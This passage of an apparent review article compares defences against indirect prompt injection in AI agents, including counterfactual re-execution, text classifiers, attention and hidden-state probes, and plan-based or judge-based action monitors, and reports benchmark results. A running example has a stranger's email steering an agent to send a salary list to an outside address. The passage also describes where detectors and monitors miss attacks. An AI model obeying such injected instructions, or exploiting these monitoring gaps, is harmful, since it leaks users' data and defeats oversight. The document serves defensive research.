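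The two systems also do different jobs. The baseline counts any path from a source to a sink as a flow, as a system that enforces labels is meant to, and this produced 106 false alarms. TaintBench rewards the narrower judgement that NeuroTaint makes. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older test sets, the two systems' F1 scores were equal or within 0.001 of each other. Other researchers wrote the labels for those sets, which test whether the agent acted unsafely.

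NeuroTaint's precision may not hold up in ordinary use, for two further reasons. First, TaintBench contains 14 cases in which the outgoing text covers the same topic as an untrusted source without drawing on it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. Such overlap is common in office work. If 100 of the 200 cases without a flow were of this kind, and NeuroTaint flagged them all, its precision would fall to about 0.65. Second, the set-up used an embedding threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies belonged to the cases without a flow, NeuroTaint was least sensitive on the cases where any alarm would be a false positive.

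Having a model review flagged scenarios can remove false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios to decide which actions software should block, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight of the 187 real flows.

The audit takes little time and compute, at 0.25 seconds per run on average and about 457 tokens per question to the judge. But it runs after the agent has finished, so NeuroTaint cannot by itself stop the call. It can show which email led to the theft of the salary list, which helps with cleaning up and with writing better rules.

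### Running the agent again before the call

To stop a call, software has to test the cause while the call is still waiting. The usual method is *counterfactual re-execution*. The software pauses the agent, changes one part of what the model has read, and has the model choose again without running any tool. Then it compares the two choices. In the email example, an ideal test would come out like this:

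| Proposed call | With the user's request hidden | With the stranger's instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Email the salary list to the outside address | The agent still proposes it | The agent no longer proposes it |
| Email the summary to Dana | The agent no longer proposes it | The agent still proposes it |

Either change lets the software tell the two emails apart. A call is suspicious if it stays the same after the software hides the request, or if it disappears after the software removes the stranger's instruction.

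MELON, a defence from 2025, runs a copy of the agent with the user's request hidden. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as comparing the agent's decision with the one it would make without the request. The copy has to act whenever the agent acts, so MELON needs about one more model call per step. It works better against attacks that add a new action, such as the email to the outside address, than against attacks that only alter an action the user requested. If hostile text changes the payee of a payment, for example, the copy may make no payment at all, and the two runs then differ just as they would for an honest payment.

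CausalArmor, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, removes each part of the context in turn and measures how much less likely the call becomes. For a call Y and a context C, the influence of a part X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The test runs only for calls that can do harm, such as sending or writing. CausalArmor divides each Δ by the number of tokens in Y and raises an alarm if the resulting value for any tool result is greater than the value for the user's request minus a margin τ. By default τ = 0, so an alarm means some tool result influenced the call more than the user's request did.

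Suppose the model gives the email to the outside address a probability of 0.8. Without the user's request it is 0.7, and without the inbox it is 0.001. These numbers are invented, but they give the request an influence of ln(0.8/0.7), or about 0.13, and the inbox an influence of ln(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7. The inbox dominates, so CausalArmor raises an alarm. (Dividing both scores by the length of the call does not change which is larger, so the length matters only when τ is not zero.)

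Companies that sell access to large models often don't reveal these probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which can process all the shortened contexts in one batch. After an alarm, another model removes the instructions from the tool result and keeps the facts. CausalArmor also blanks out any reasoning the agent has written since it read that result, because reasoning that already justifies sending the list may lead the agent to send it anyway. The agent then chooses again. Averaged over the paper's experiments, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with the reasoning blanked out and 1.75% without this step. An alarm adds two calls to large models, while a harmful-looking tool call that passes the test adds only the batch.

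### Weakening the instruction but keeping the facts

Deleting the whole inbox would be a poor test of the summary for Dana, because the agent can't summarise messages it hasn't seen. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrites tool results instead of deleting them. A language model does this in up to three passes. It turns structured data, which can look like a tool call, into ordinary sentences. It changes commands into reports, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says to send the report. It also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The rewriting is supposed to preserve names, amounts and addresses.

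AttriGuard then gives the agent the original request, the rewritten results and an exact copy of the agent's own earlier actions. Without that copy, the two runs could drift apart for harmless reasons, such as reading two files in a different order, and every later comparison would be meaningless. For each call that the agent has proposed, the check works as follows:

1. If the second run contains no call to the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
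2. If the second run contains the same call with the same arguments, the call goes ahead.
3. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task. The real call always uses the original text, because rewriting can damage details that a tool needs. He et al. found that running the agent on the rewritten text gave a worse balance of security and utility.

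AgentSentry, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, call a method of "temporal causal diagnostics", combines both columns of the table above. Each time a tool returns something, it can compare four versions of the next step:

| User's request | Tool result | What the version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | What the agent is about to do |
| Replaced by a probe | Original | Whether the text tries to steer the agent, and towards what |
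| Replaced by a probe | Suspect passages removed | Whether that steering came from those passages |
| Original | Suspect passages removed | Whether the planned action survives without them |

The probe is a fixed prompt that asks the model whether anything in the tool result attempts to control it and instructs it to quote any such passages word for word. Ordinary software then removes those passages. The main alarm goes off only if both the planned action and the action revealed by the probe disappear when the passages are removed and the user's request is kept.

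In the email example, the agent proposes to open the salary list in the original version. The probe identifies the stranger's instruction, and software removes it. If the agent goes straight to the summary once the user's request is restored, AgentSentry raises an alarm, then lets the agent continue from the cleaned text. It permits an outside action only if policy allows the tool, and if the user's request, trusted data or the remaining text supports the action's sensitive arguments.

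AgentSentry can also raise an alarm if, over the last three tool results, the agent's actions depend less and less on the user's request, or more and more on passages that the probe identified. This helps when an agent gathers too much data early on and then makes a call that looks normal. Finally, AgentSentry stores harmful actions that earlier probes uncovered and raises an alarm if the agent proposes one of them soon afterwards.

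Continuing from cleaned text after an alarm matters more for utility than for safety. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared full AgentSentry with a version that stopped the task at every alarm. No attack succeeded against either, but the full version completed 92% of the attacked tasks, compared with 55% for the version that stopped.

### How well the four tests work

Zhang and colleagues ran all four defences on the newer AgentDojo, which has 949 attack cases. The table shows their results, in percent, for Qwen3-Max, the strongest agent model they used. Attack success and utility under attack are averages over three families of attack. A false alarm is any needless intervention in one of the 97 harmless tasks, including a clean-up that lets the task continue.

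| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 57.7 | 85.6 | 0.0 |
| MELON | 1.7 | 41.1 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| CausalArmor | 12.0 | 53.4 | 69.1 | 66.0 |
| AttriGuard | 7.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 23.7 |
| AgentSentry | 0.0 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 4.1 |

MELON let few attacks succeed but left the agent less useful under attack than having no defence, mainly because it stops tasks in uncertain cases. On attacked office tasks, the agent made an average of 4.5 model calls without a defence, 7.9 with AttriGuard and 9.6 with AgentSentry. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised model calls from 4.5 to 8.0 per task and running time from 17 to 38 seconds.

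Zhang and colleagues built AgentSentry, so the ranking needs an independent test, especially as two of the rivals did much better in their own developers' tests. AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, reported that no standard attacks succeeded against it on four models, with a utility loss of about 3% and twice the token use. When attackers knew the defence and could try repeatedly, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5 to 82.0% for the other defences tested. But the developers had excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases as outside AttriGuard's purpose. This exclusion and the change of models could each explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' later result.

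The discrepancy is larger for CausalArmor. Its developers reported almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo and little loss of utility. On DoomArena, where an attacking model adapts to the conversation, it cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7% with Gemini 3 Pro, while utility without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Most of those tests used a Gemma model to estimate influence on Gemini agents, and Kim and colleagues found that this related family worked better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues used GPT and Qwen agents. A small model from another family may estimate influence on these agents poorly, which could explain the discrepancy, but neither paper tests this directly.

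No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on this mix of attacks extends to 0.39%. In a separate set of longer tasks, with up to 24 documents or other items between the injection and its effect, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. CausalArmor let through 37 of the same attacks and AttriGuard 71. MELON let through 32, but in every task it withheld the email that the user had asked for, so its utility was zero.

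### Where a counterfactual misleads

**When two sources prompt the same action**, removing one at a time can miss the influence of both. Suppose an agent fetches two web pages in separate calls, and either page is enough to prompt the same payment. The payment has a probability of 0.8 with both pages, 0.78 with either one missing, and 0.001 with neither. Each page then has an influence of ln(0.8/0.78), or 0.025, while the two together have an influence of 6.7. If the user's request scores 0.13, as it did above, CausalArmor raises no alarm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that influence spread over several passages weakens their signal.

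NeuroTaint's judge has the same difficulty because it also neutralises one source at a time. Cai and colleagues report both sources when the two jointly cause a decision. That works if each is necessary, since removing either one stops the call. If either is sufficient, the correct judgement for each source is that the call would happen without it. AttriGuard avoids the problem by rewriting all the tool results together, but it can't identify which of them was responsible.

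The user and an attacker can also jointly cause a call. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a forged bill supplies the account number. AttriGuard deliberately keeps the number as a fact the task needs, so the payment passes its test. AgentSentry stopped 17 of the 19 adapted attacks that worked on the undefended agent, but failed in the same way on the other two. In both, the hostile text supplied a false recipient as plain information, so there was no instruction to remove. A rule about where values may come from, like ROPE's, would stop the forged number but would also block genuine bills.

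**Random variation** can make a call disappear even when untrusted text did not cause it. If a legitimate call appears in 90% of identical runs, a single rerun will miss it 10% of the time. Over ten independent calls, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. AttriGuard reduces these errors by tolerating small differences in arguments. It also instructs the agent to make all independent calls in the same step, because a call that merely comes later in the second run would otherwise look like an attack.

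AgentSentry runs each version once, with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. It counts any difference in a tool's arguments, even a reworded message, as a different action. That would produce many false alarms if the main test didn't also require evidence from the probe. Repeating each version would give a better estimate, but every repeat adds model calls before the agent can act.

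**In some tasks, the user wants the agent's action to depend on untrusted text.** He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, and Bob otherwise. Without the page, the agent can't know whom to email. AttriGuard should handle this case, because its rewriting preserves facts such as the page's language. It would still have reason to block an email to Carol, whom the user never mentioned.

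CausalArmor's test is more likely to flag such tasks because it removes whole tool results. Nearly every word in the summary for Dana depends on the inbox, while the user's request mainly determines that an email is sent and who receives it. The inbox could easily outweigh the request even in a run with no injection. CausalArmor would then clean the inbox text and let the agent try again, so Dana might still get her summary, but CausalArmor would have intervened when there was no attack. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues counted so many false alarms.

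AgentSentry removes a passage only if its probe quotes it and the action depends on it. In the test against adapted attacks, it intervened in 6 of 36 harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had it clean the text after every positive probe, without checking for dependence, it intervened in 21 of the 36. It can still remove a passage the task needs, such as steps the user wants the agent to follow.

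When a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, the file causes every action, as the user intends. An attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item to make the agent act on it. He et al. excluded such tasks because the counterfactual test gives the same result for the user's items and the attacker's. To separate them, a system needs information about who may write to the list, or a limit on what any item can make the agent do.

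## What can detectors find in the text and inside the model?

Counterfactual tests can begin only after the agent has proposed a tool call, and most require running a model again. A detector that scores an email when it arrives, or examines the model's internal state just after the model reads the email, can raise an alarm earlier and often with less computation.

### Classifiers that read only the text

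A text classifier for detecting injections is usually a small language model that scores a passage instead of writing a reply. Developers train it on passages labelled as harmless or as containing an injection, and software flags any passage that scores above a chosen threshold. PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard both work this way. DataSentinel develops a different idea, *known-answer detection*, in which a model receives the suspect text together with an instruction to repeat a particular key. If the reply lacks the key, something in the text has probably drawn the model away from its instruction, and the detector flags the text.

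In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these detectors with their own on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and WASP. They also included gpt-oss-safeguard, a general moderation model from OpenAI that they adapted to look for injections. The AgentDojo figures come from 200 randomly chosen cases with GPT-4o-mini. The WASP figures come from a GPT-4o web agent reading its first page, so utility there is the share of correct next steps, not of finished tasks. All figures are percentages.

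| Detector | AgentDojo: utility without attack | AgentDojo: attack success | WASP: utility without attack | WASP: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 22 | 99 | 31 |
| PromptGuard | 40 | 13 | 99 | 26 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| DataSentinel | 70 | 14 | 42 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73 | 7 | 99 | 4 |
| AgentWatcher | 71 | 1 | 99 | 2 |

Neither PIGuard nor PromptGuard did well on both sets. PIGuard removed nearly all of the web agent's utility, so it must have flagged most of the harmless pages. PromptGuard preserved the web agent's utility but stopped few attacks, and on AgentDojo it cut task completion by almost half.

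Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, found that detection was similarly uneven on simpler text tasks. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PromptGuard scored 0.999 on reading comprehension but only 0.773 on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

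Long documents are even harder for detectors. According to Wang and colleagues, one type of attack on a task of summarising long government reports succeeded 86% of the time without a defence, 86% with PromptGuard and 80% with PIGuard. DataSentinel cut this to 12%, but it also lowered the quality score of the summaries from 0.31 to 0.07 even when there was no attack.

False alarms are common because ordinary documents are full of instructions. A colleague may email a request to return a form by Friday, and a recipe is mostly instructions. A classifier that receives only the passage has no information about whether the user wants the agent to act on it. With a higher threshold, it flags fewer of these texts but also misses attacks that use the same polite wording.

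### AgentWatcher applies written rules to the influential passages

AgentWatcher gives its detector the user's task as well as the text. It waits until the agent has proposed an action, which it uses mainly to find the passages worth checking. It relies on *attention*: when a model processes a token, each of its many attention heads spreads a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the tokens it can draw on. The check has three steps:

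1. A separate open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the user's request, everything the agent has fetched and the proposed action. For each fetched token, AgentWatcher averages the attention it receives from the tokens of the action, over all heads and layers.
2. AgentWatcher finds the run of 10 tokens with the highest average and keeps it with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It does this three times, which gives at most 630 tokens.
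3. A monitor model with 4 billion parameters receives these passages, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the action and a list of rules. It writes a short justification and a verdict, and quotes the suspect instruction if it finds one.

Ten rules describe injections, such as text that asks for secrets, adds a task the user didn't set or poses as a system message. For agents, three more rules exempt instructions that the task requires, instructions that lead to a necessary tool call, and content from a source the user named. The stranger's email matches several of the ten. But it's unclear whether the last exemption applies, because the user asked for a summary of the unread email, which includes the stranger's message. The rule's example is an email from a named person, Alice, so the exemption probably isn't meant to cover a whole inbox, but the monitor model has to infer that.

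Written rules can cover harm that origin checks like ROPE's don't catch, such as a phishing link in a message to the right person. With AgentWatcher, an operator could add a rule that any instruction to promote a product counts as an injection.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on AgentDojo with seven models. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, and utility fell by no more than four percentage points. Selecting passages for the monitor contributed little to this, since attack success was the same and utility was 70% instead of 71% when the monitor read the entire context. Selection helped more in a code-completion test, where it cut attack success from 10% to 3%. Training the monitor on 20,000 examples, half of them with injections, also made only a small difference. Most of the protection seems to come from a small general-purpose model that reads the rules and the user's task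 together.

Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so the developers recommend it only before risky tool calls. They also tested attacks adapted to the monitor, and at most 9% succeeded, but these tests used code completion, not agent tasks.

A monitor that knows the user's task can still raise false alarms. In one AgentDyn case, the user wanted a set of pencils, and the context included a harmless email from Alice asking for a light bulb to be bought through her account and giving her password. The monitor flagged the email as an injection, which was reasonable under the rules because the email asked for a purchase outside the user's task.

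### TaskTracker and Attention Tracker measure the model's reaction

The same words can affect two models differently, or one model differently under two system prompts. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, therefore built TaskTracker to measure what a text does to the model that reads it. TaskTracker records the hidden state of the last token twice, first when the model has read only the user's request, and again when it has also read the external text. For layer l of the model, it computes

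Δₗ = hₗ(request and text) − hₗ(request)

A linear classifier then multiplies each number in Δ by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Because TaskTracker subtracts the state produced by the request alone, one classifier can work for many user tasks.

To train the classifier, Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted harmless extra tasks, such as trivia questions, into Wikipedia-style paragraphs. They then tested it on kinds of text that weren't in the training data, including malicious instructions. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on all six models, better than PromptGuard and the commercial classifier Prompt Shields.

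In these tests, models answered questions about paragraphs and used no tools. TaskTracker also treats any instruction in external text that the model might follow as a violation, even if the instruction is harmless. That definition suits a search assistant that should only answer questions, but an agent working through a to-do list at the user's request would set off the alarm for doing what the user wanted.

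Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, uses attention weights. The idea is that an injection draws attention away from the user's instruction and towards the data. Let A(I) be the attention that one head gives to the instruction, measured from the last token of the input, and A(D) the attention it gives to the data. The head's *focus score* is

F = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

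If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.2 to the data, its focus score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If an injection shifts these to 0.1 and 0.4, the score drops to 0.2. Attention Tracker uses harmless and hostile examples to find heads whose focus score falls sharply under attack. It then averages those heads' scores and raises an alarm when the average is below a threshold. Hung and colleagues selected the heads on synthetic data and reported that they worked on other data without retraining.

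### Attention Tracker on agent tasks

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested that claim on tool results from agent benchmarks. They used models of at most 9 billion parameters from the same five families as the original work, and also built a trained alternative called AttnDA. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. "Same source" means they trained the method on other examples from the same data set.

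| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker matched its originally reported performance on short prompts but performed close to chance on AgentDojo. Using AgentDojo examples to choose new attention heads barely helped.

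AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these figures don't show how accurate a threshold chosen on one data set would be on another. With Llama 3, harmless cases had clearly higher focus scores than attacked ones on short prompts, but the two groups' scores largely overlapped on AgentDojo. A threshold set on short prompts would therefore be of little use on AgentDojo, and no new threshold would separate its cases well either.

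AttnDA keeps every head and gives each one a weight of roughly

w = (μ_attack − μ_harmless) / (σ²_attack + σ²_harmless)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that head's focus score in the training examples. The detector's score is the weighted sum over all heads. A head whose focus on the instruction *rises* under attack gets a positive weight, while Attention Tracker discards it. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in one small Qwen model had positive weights, which helps explain why the original method failed there. In long, structured tool results, an injection doesn't simply pull attention away from the user.

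AttnDA's score of 0.94 depends on training examples from AgentDojo. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other three sets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65. Their AgentDojo data had only 51 samples, from the banking and Slack environments. An operator would need labelled examples from their own agent, including attacks, and would probably have to collect more when the agent got new tools.

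### Will the model obey?

In the email example, an injection is present as soon as the inbox enters the context, even if the model ignores the stranger and writes the summary without opening the salary list, as many models would. The detectors above are mostly meant to establish whether an injection is present, but the basic known-answer test instead measures how easily the model gives in to one. Qin and colleagues found that the test was no better than guessing with Qwen3-8B, which kept repeating the key even when an injection was present, but reached an AUROC of 0.98 with Gemma 2 2B, which is easily misled.

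Their own detector, BASIS, has a probe for each question. Both probes are linear classifiers that take one ratio per attention head, computed like the focus score while the model reads its input, before it writes anything. The presence probe is trained on harmless and attacked inputs. The obedience probe is trained only on attacked inputs, labelled by whether the model followed the injection in an earlier trial run. BASIS rejects an input only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

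To measure the benefit, Qin and colleagues counted how often a defence rejects attacked inputs that the model would have resisted anyway. They gave Qwen3-8B 500 attacked sentiment-judging inputs under each of six prompts, which differed in how firmly they told the model to stick to its task. The model resisted 322 of the inputs with the weakest prompt and all 500 with the two strongest. BASIS rejected 12.4% of the resisted inputs with the weakest prompt and almost none with the strongest. The other detectors rejected 86 to 100% of the resisted inputs, depending on the detector and the prompt.

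BASIS missed some attacks. With the second-weakest prompt, the model obeyed 265 injections and BASIS let through 19 of them, about 7%. With the next stronger prompt, the model obeyed 43 and BASIS let through nine, about 21%. The probes for presence and obedience relied on largely different heads, about ten per task for presence and 100 to 300 for obedience, which suggests that the model processes the two separately.

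It isn't clear how well this would work for agents. The presence probe had a perfect AUROC, but Attention Tracker also had one on the same data and then performed close to chance on AgentDojo. The obedience probe predicts obedience only in the model's next reply, but an injection that the model resists stays in an agent's context and could still influence a later step.

Tests on agents give better evidence about detecting an injection's presence. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* tested linear probes on eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes used the hidden state just before the model begins its reply to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 for attacks, environments and system prompts that were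 all absent from the training data. These figures are slightly inflated because each model's figure comes from the layer that did best on the test data.

The same probes can detect an injection even when the agent follows it. When an automated search rewrote injections until they took over the agent, the probes' AUROC was still above 0.99 on both models tested. The search selected for text that misled the agent, not the probe, so this result is little evidence of how the probes would perform against an attacker who targets them. When the probe triggered a short piece of reasoning about injections at the start of the model's reply, attack success on difficult AgentDojo settings fell from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

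There is less evidence on predicting whether an agent will obey an injected instruction. The same paper cites one study, by Zhu and colleagues, that separates the internal states of hijacked agents from those of unaffected ones, and describes the study's data set as relatively small.

### What else can produce a high score?

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the attacked examples from the clean ones, which may not be the attack. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots of web pages, to detect injections shown as a banner on the screen. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then tested it on other banners with the same position, size and colour.

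| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of the real injection against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real injection | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured block without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored meaningless characters as high as real injections, so its near-perfect result mostly reflects whether a banner with text was present. It did rank the real injection above a harmless instruction in 90% of the matched pairs, so it may have detected some of the meaning, but there were only five different harmless instructions and 20 test runs.

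The probe scored only 0.705 on injections in the page's text and 0.771 on those in tool results, while a classifier with four simple features, such as the length of the prompt, scored a perfect 1 on both. One feature was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which was zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. This classifier would be useless in practice because no real deployment has a clean version to compare with, but its perfect score shows that the test data could be sorted without considering what the text said. When Li and colleagues compared injections with harmless text of about the same length, the probe usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

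Li and colleagues used one model and 80 recorded tasks, and they call any wider conclusion a conjecture. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* attributes the problem to small training sets. Its probes also fitted peculiarities of the training data when there were few examples, but the gap between their performance on training data and on unseen data narrowed as the number of examples grew. A probe trained on AgentDojo scored 0.965 on examples from InjecAgent and AgentDyn.

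Kawasaki and Lee's results suggest the opposite. They trained a similar classifier on the last layer's hidden states, and it averaged only 0.58 on data sets it wasn't trained on. They had far fewer agent examples and didn't search for the best layer, and either could account for much of the difference.

Even with more data and new test sets, a probe may be detecting any out-of-place instruction rather than attacks specifically. In all these benchmarks, an attack adds an instruction to a tool result that would otherwise mostly contain facts, so such a probe would work across benchmarks. It would also flag harmless requests, such as a colleague asking for a form back by Friday. To rule this out, a test needs harmless instructions in the same position and of the same length as the attacks.

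### Access to the model

Anyone can run a text classifier, because it needs only the text. AgentWatcher also works with closed models such as GPT-4o, because it takes its attention weights from a separate open model. TaskTracker, Attention Tracker, AttnDA, BASIS and the hidden-state probes need the model's internal values, so only people who run the model themselves can use them. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites this requirement as a reason for building a detector that reads only the log of an agent's tool calls.

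Extracting attention can also take a lot of memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing the full attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, while a hidden-state classifier needed 2.2. Both attention methods use only the weights from the last token, so better software could avoid most of the extra memory use.

A customer of a closed model can run a small open model alongside it and probe that model for signs of an injection. In tests of the hidden-state probes, Qwen3-8B read the records of agents based on other models, and its probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. This works because the injection is in the text, which any model can read. But whether Qwen3-8B would obey the injection and open the salary list is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do, because obedience depends on the model that acts.

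## What can monitors find in the agent's actions?

Whoever runs the software around an agent can see its tool calls, even if the model is closed. But an email to an outside address could be an attack or something the user asked for, so a monitor can't identify the attack from the call alone. It has to compare the call with something else, such as a plan for the task, the purpose of the request, or patterns learned from earlier runs.

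### DRIFT compares each call with a plan

A user's request is often enough to predict most of the calls an agent will make. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, proposed drawing up a plan from it that, unlike CaMeL's fixed program, can change during the task:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model reads the request and lists the shortest sequence of functions that would complete it. For each function, it also writes a checklist of the arguments, including the form each should take and any earlier result it depends on.
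2. When the agent proposes a call, DRIFT compares the function with the sequence and the arguments with the checklist. If both match, the call runs.
3. If the function departs from the sequence, a model classifies it as *read* (it only looks at data), *write* (it changes data) or *execute* (it affects an outside party, for example by sending email). DRIFT approves reads. For the other two classes, a model judges whether the calls so far still serve the request. If they do, the new call runs and becomes part of the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user.
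4. When a tool returns a result, another model looks for instructions that conflict with the request, and ordinary software masks them before the result enters the agent's memory.

In the email example, the plan is to read the inbox and send an email to Dana. Step 4 may remove the stranger's instruction as soon as it arrives. If it doesn't, the agent calls the file tool. That tool isn't in the plan, but DRIFT allows the call because opening a file only reads data. The agent then proposes the email to the outside address. The email tool is in the plan, so checking only the sequence of tool calls could miss the theft. The argument check in step 2 catches it if the checklist requires the recipient to be Dana. By then the salary list is in the agent's context, so figures from it could still reach Dana in the summary, as they could with ROPE.

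Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The figures are percentages.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Fixed plan | 43.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| Plan that can change | 58.5 | 45.8 | 5.4 |
| Plan that can change, with text removal (full DRIFT) | 57.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 |
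| Text removal only | 61.5 | 50.1 | 9.0 |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks, mainly because it failed those that needed three or more tool calls. Allowing changes to the plan recovered most of the lost tasks but let more attacks through. Removing injected text then offset that increase. It also covers attacks that target the agent's final reply and so don't cause a wrong tool call.

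DRIFT also worked with stronger models of the same period. It cut attack success from 51.7% to 1.7% with GPT-4o, and from 37.1% to 1.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's utility without an attack fell from 78.3% to 73.4%. AgentDyn reports that DRIFT and every other defence it tested did poorly on the benchmark's replanning tasks.

DRIFT acts before a tool call runs. It needs the user's request and a description of each tool, but no examples of attacks. It typically raises false alarms on legitimate messages or changes that the planner didn't foresee, especially when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says. On the six AgentDojo tasks of this kind, the undefended agent completed 25.7%, the agent with DRIFT completed 17.8%, and the agent with CaMeL completed none. These tests had no user to answer DRIFT's questions, so every question counted as a refusal. Some of the blocked tasks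 could succeed with a real user answering.

### Task Shield and AlignmentCheck ask whether a call serves the request

A monitor can also use a judge model instead of a plan to decide whether each call helps with the user's request. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Task Shield* that this is a better test than whether an action is harmful, because an injected instruction can look harmless and still be unrelated to the task.

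Task Shield has a model extract every instruction from each new message. Instructions from the user form a list of tasks. For an instruction e from anywhere else, including a tool call that the agent proposes, the model scores how much e contributes to each user task t, from 0 to 1. Task Shield then adds up the scores:

C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + …

If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It stops a misaligned tool call, warns the agent and reminds it of the user's tasks. If the instruction is in a tool result, the agent receives the result with a warning attached. Preparatory steps can pass this test. For example, when the user wants to book a meeting room, a call that looks up free rooms scores high.

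Opening the salary list should score zero, because a summary of the inbox doesn't require it. Task Shield can therefore stop the theft one call earlier than DRIFT's argument check. The outside address should also fail, since Jia and colleagues count an email to Bob as misaligned when the user asked for one to Alice. But any total above zero passes, so the call to open the salary list would run if the judge gave it even a small score for contributing to the summary.

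On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut attack success from 47.7% to 2.1%. Utility rose from 69.1% to 73.2% without an attack and from 50.1% to 69.8% under attack. Each task ran only once, so the gain without an attack, about four tasks out of 97, could be chance. Jia and colleagues list adaptive attacks as a weakness because Task Shield's judge is a language model that reads untrusted text, but they didn't test such attacks.

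AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of Meta's open-source guardrails, reduces that exposure (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). Its judge receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and calls, and the latest action. It doesn't receive tool results, which could contain text aimed at the judge, but hostile text can still reach the judge if the agent repeats it in its reasoning. Without the tool results, the judge can't verify that an address the agent looked up belongs to Dana.

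The judge's instructions are lenient. An action that is only indirectly related to the goal passes, and so does an unrelated action with no apparent effect. When in doubt, the judge should assume the action is fine. In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The judge approved the first visit, then flagged a call to a third site that the user hadn't mentioned.

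With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of attacks on Meta's own test set of 600 scenarios, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. On stored AgentDojo runs from ten models, it cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9% and utility from 47.7% to 43.1%. The drop in utility means the judge wrongly flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs that had succeeded. The 2.9% figure may be too low, because Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as prevented if the judge flagged anything in the run, even if the flag came after the harmful call.

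Judge quality matters a great deal. Llama judges with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters also blocked many attacks on AgentDojo, but they severely reduced utility. In one attacked run, the agent abandoned a shopping task and listed saved apartments instead. The smallest judge correctly reported a problem, but it identified the problem as a search for the products the user wanted to buy.

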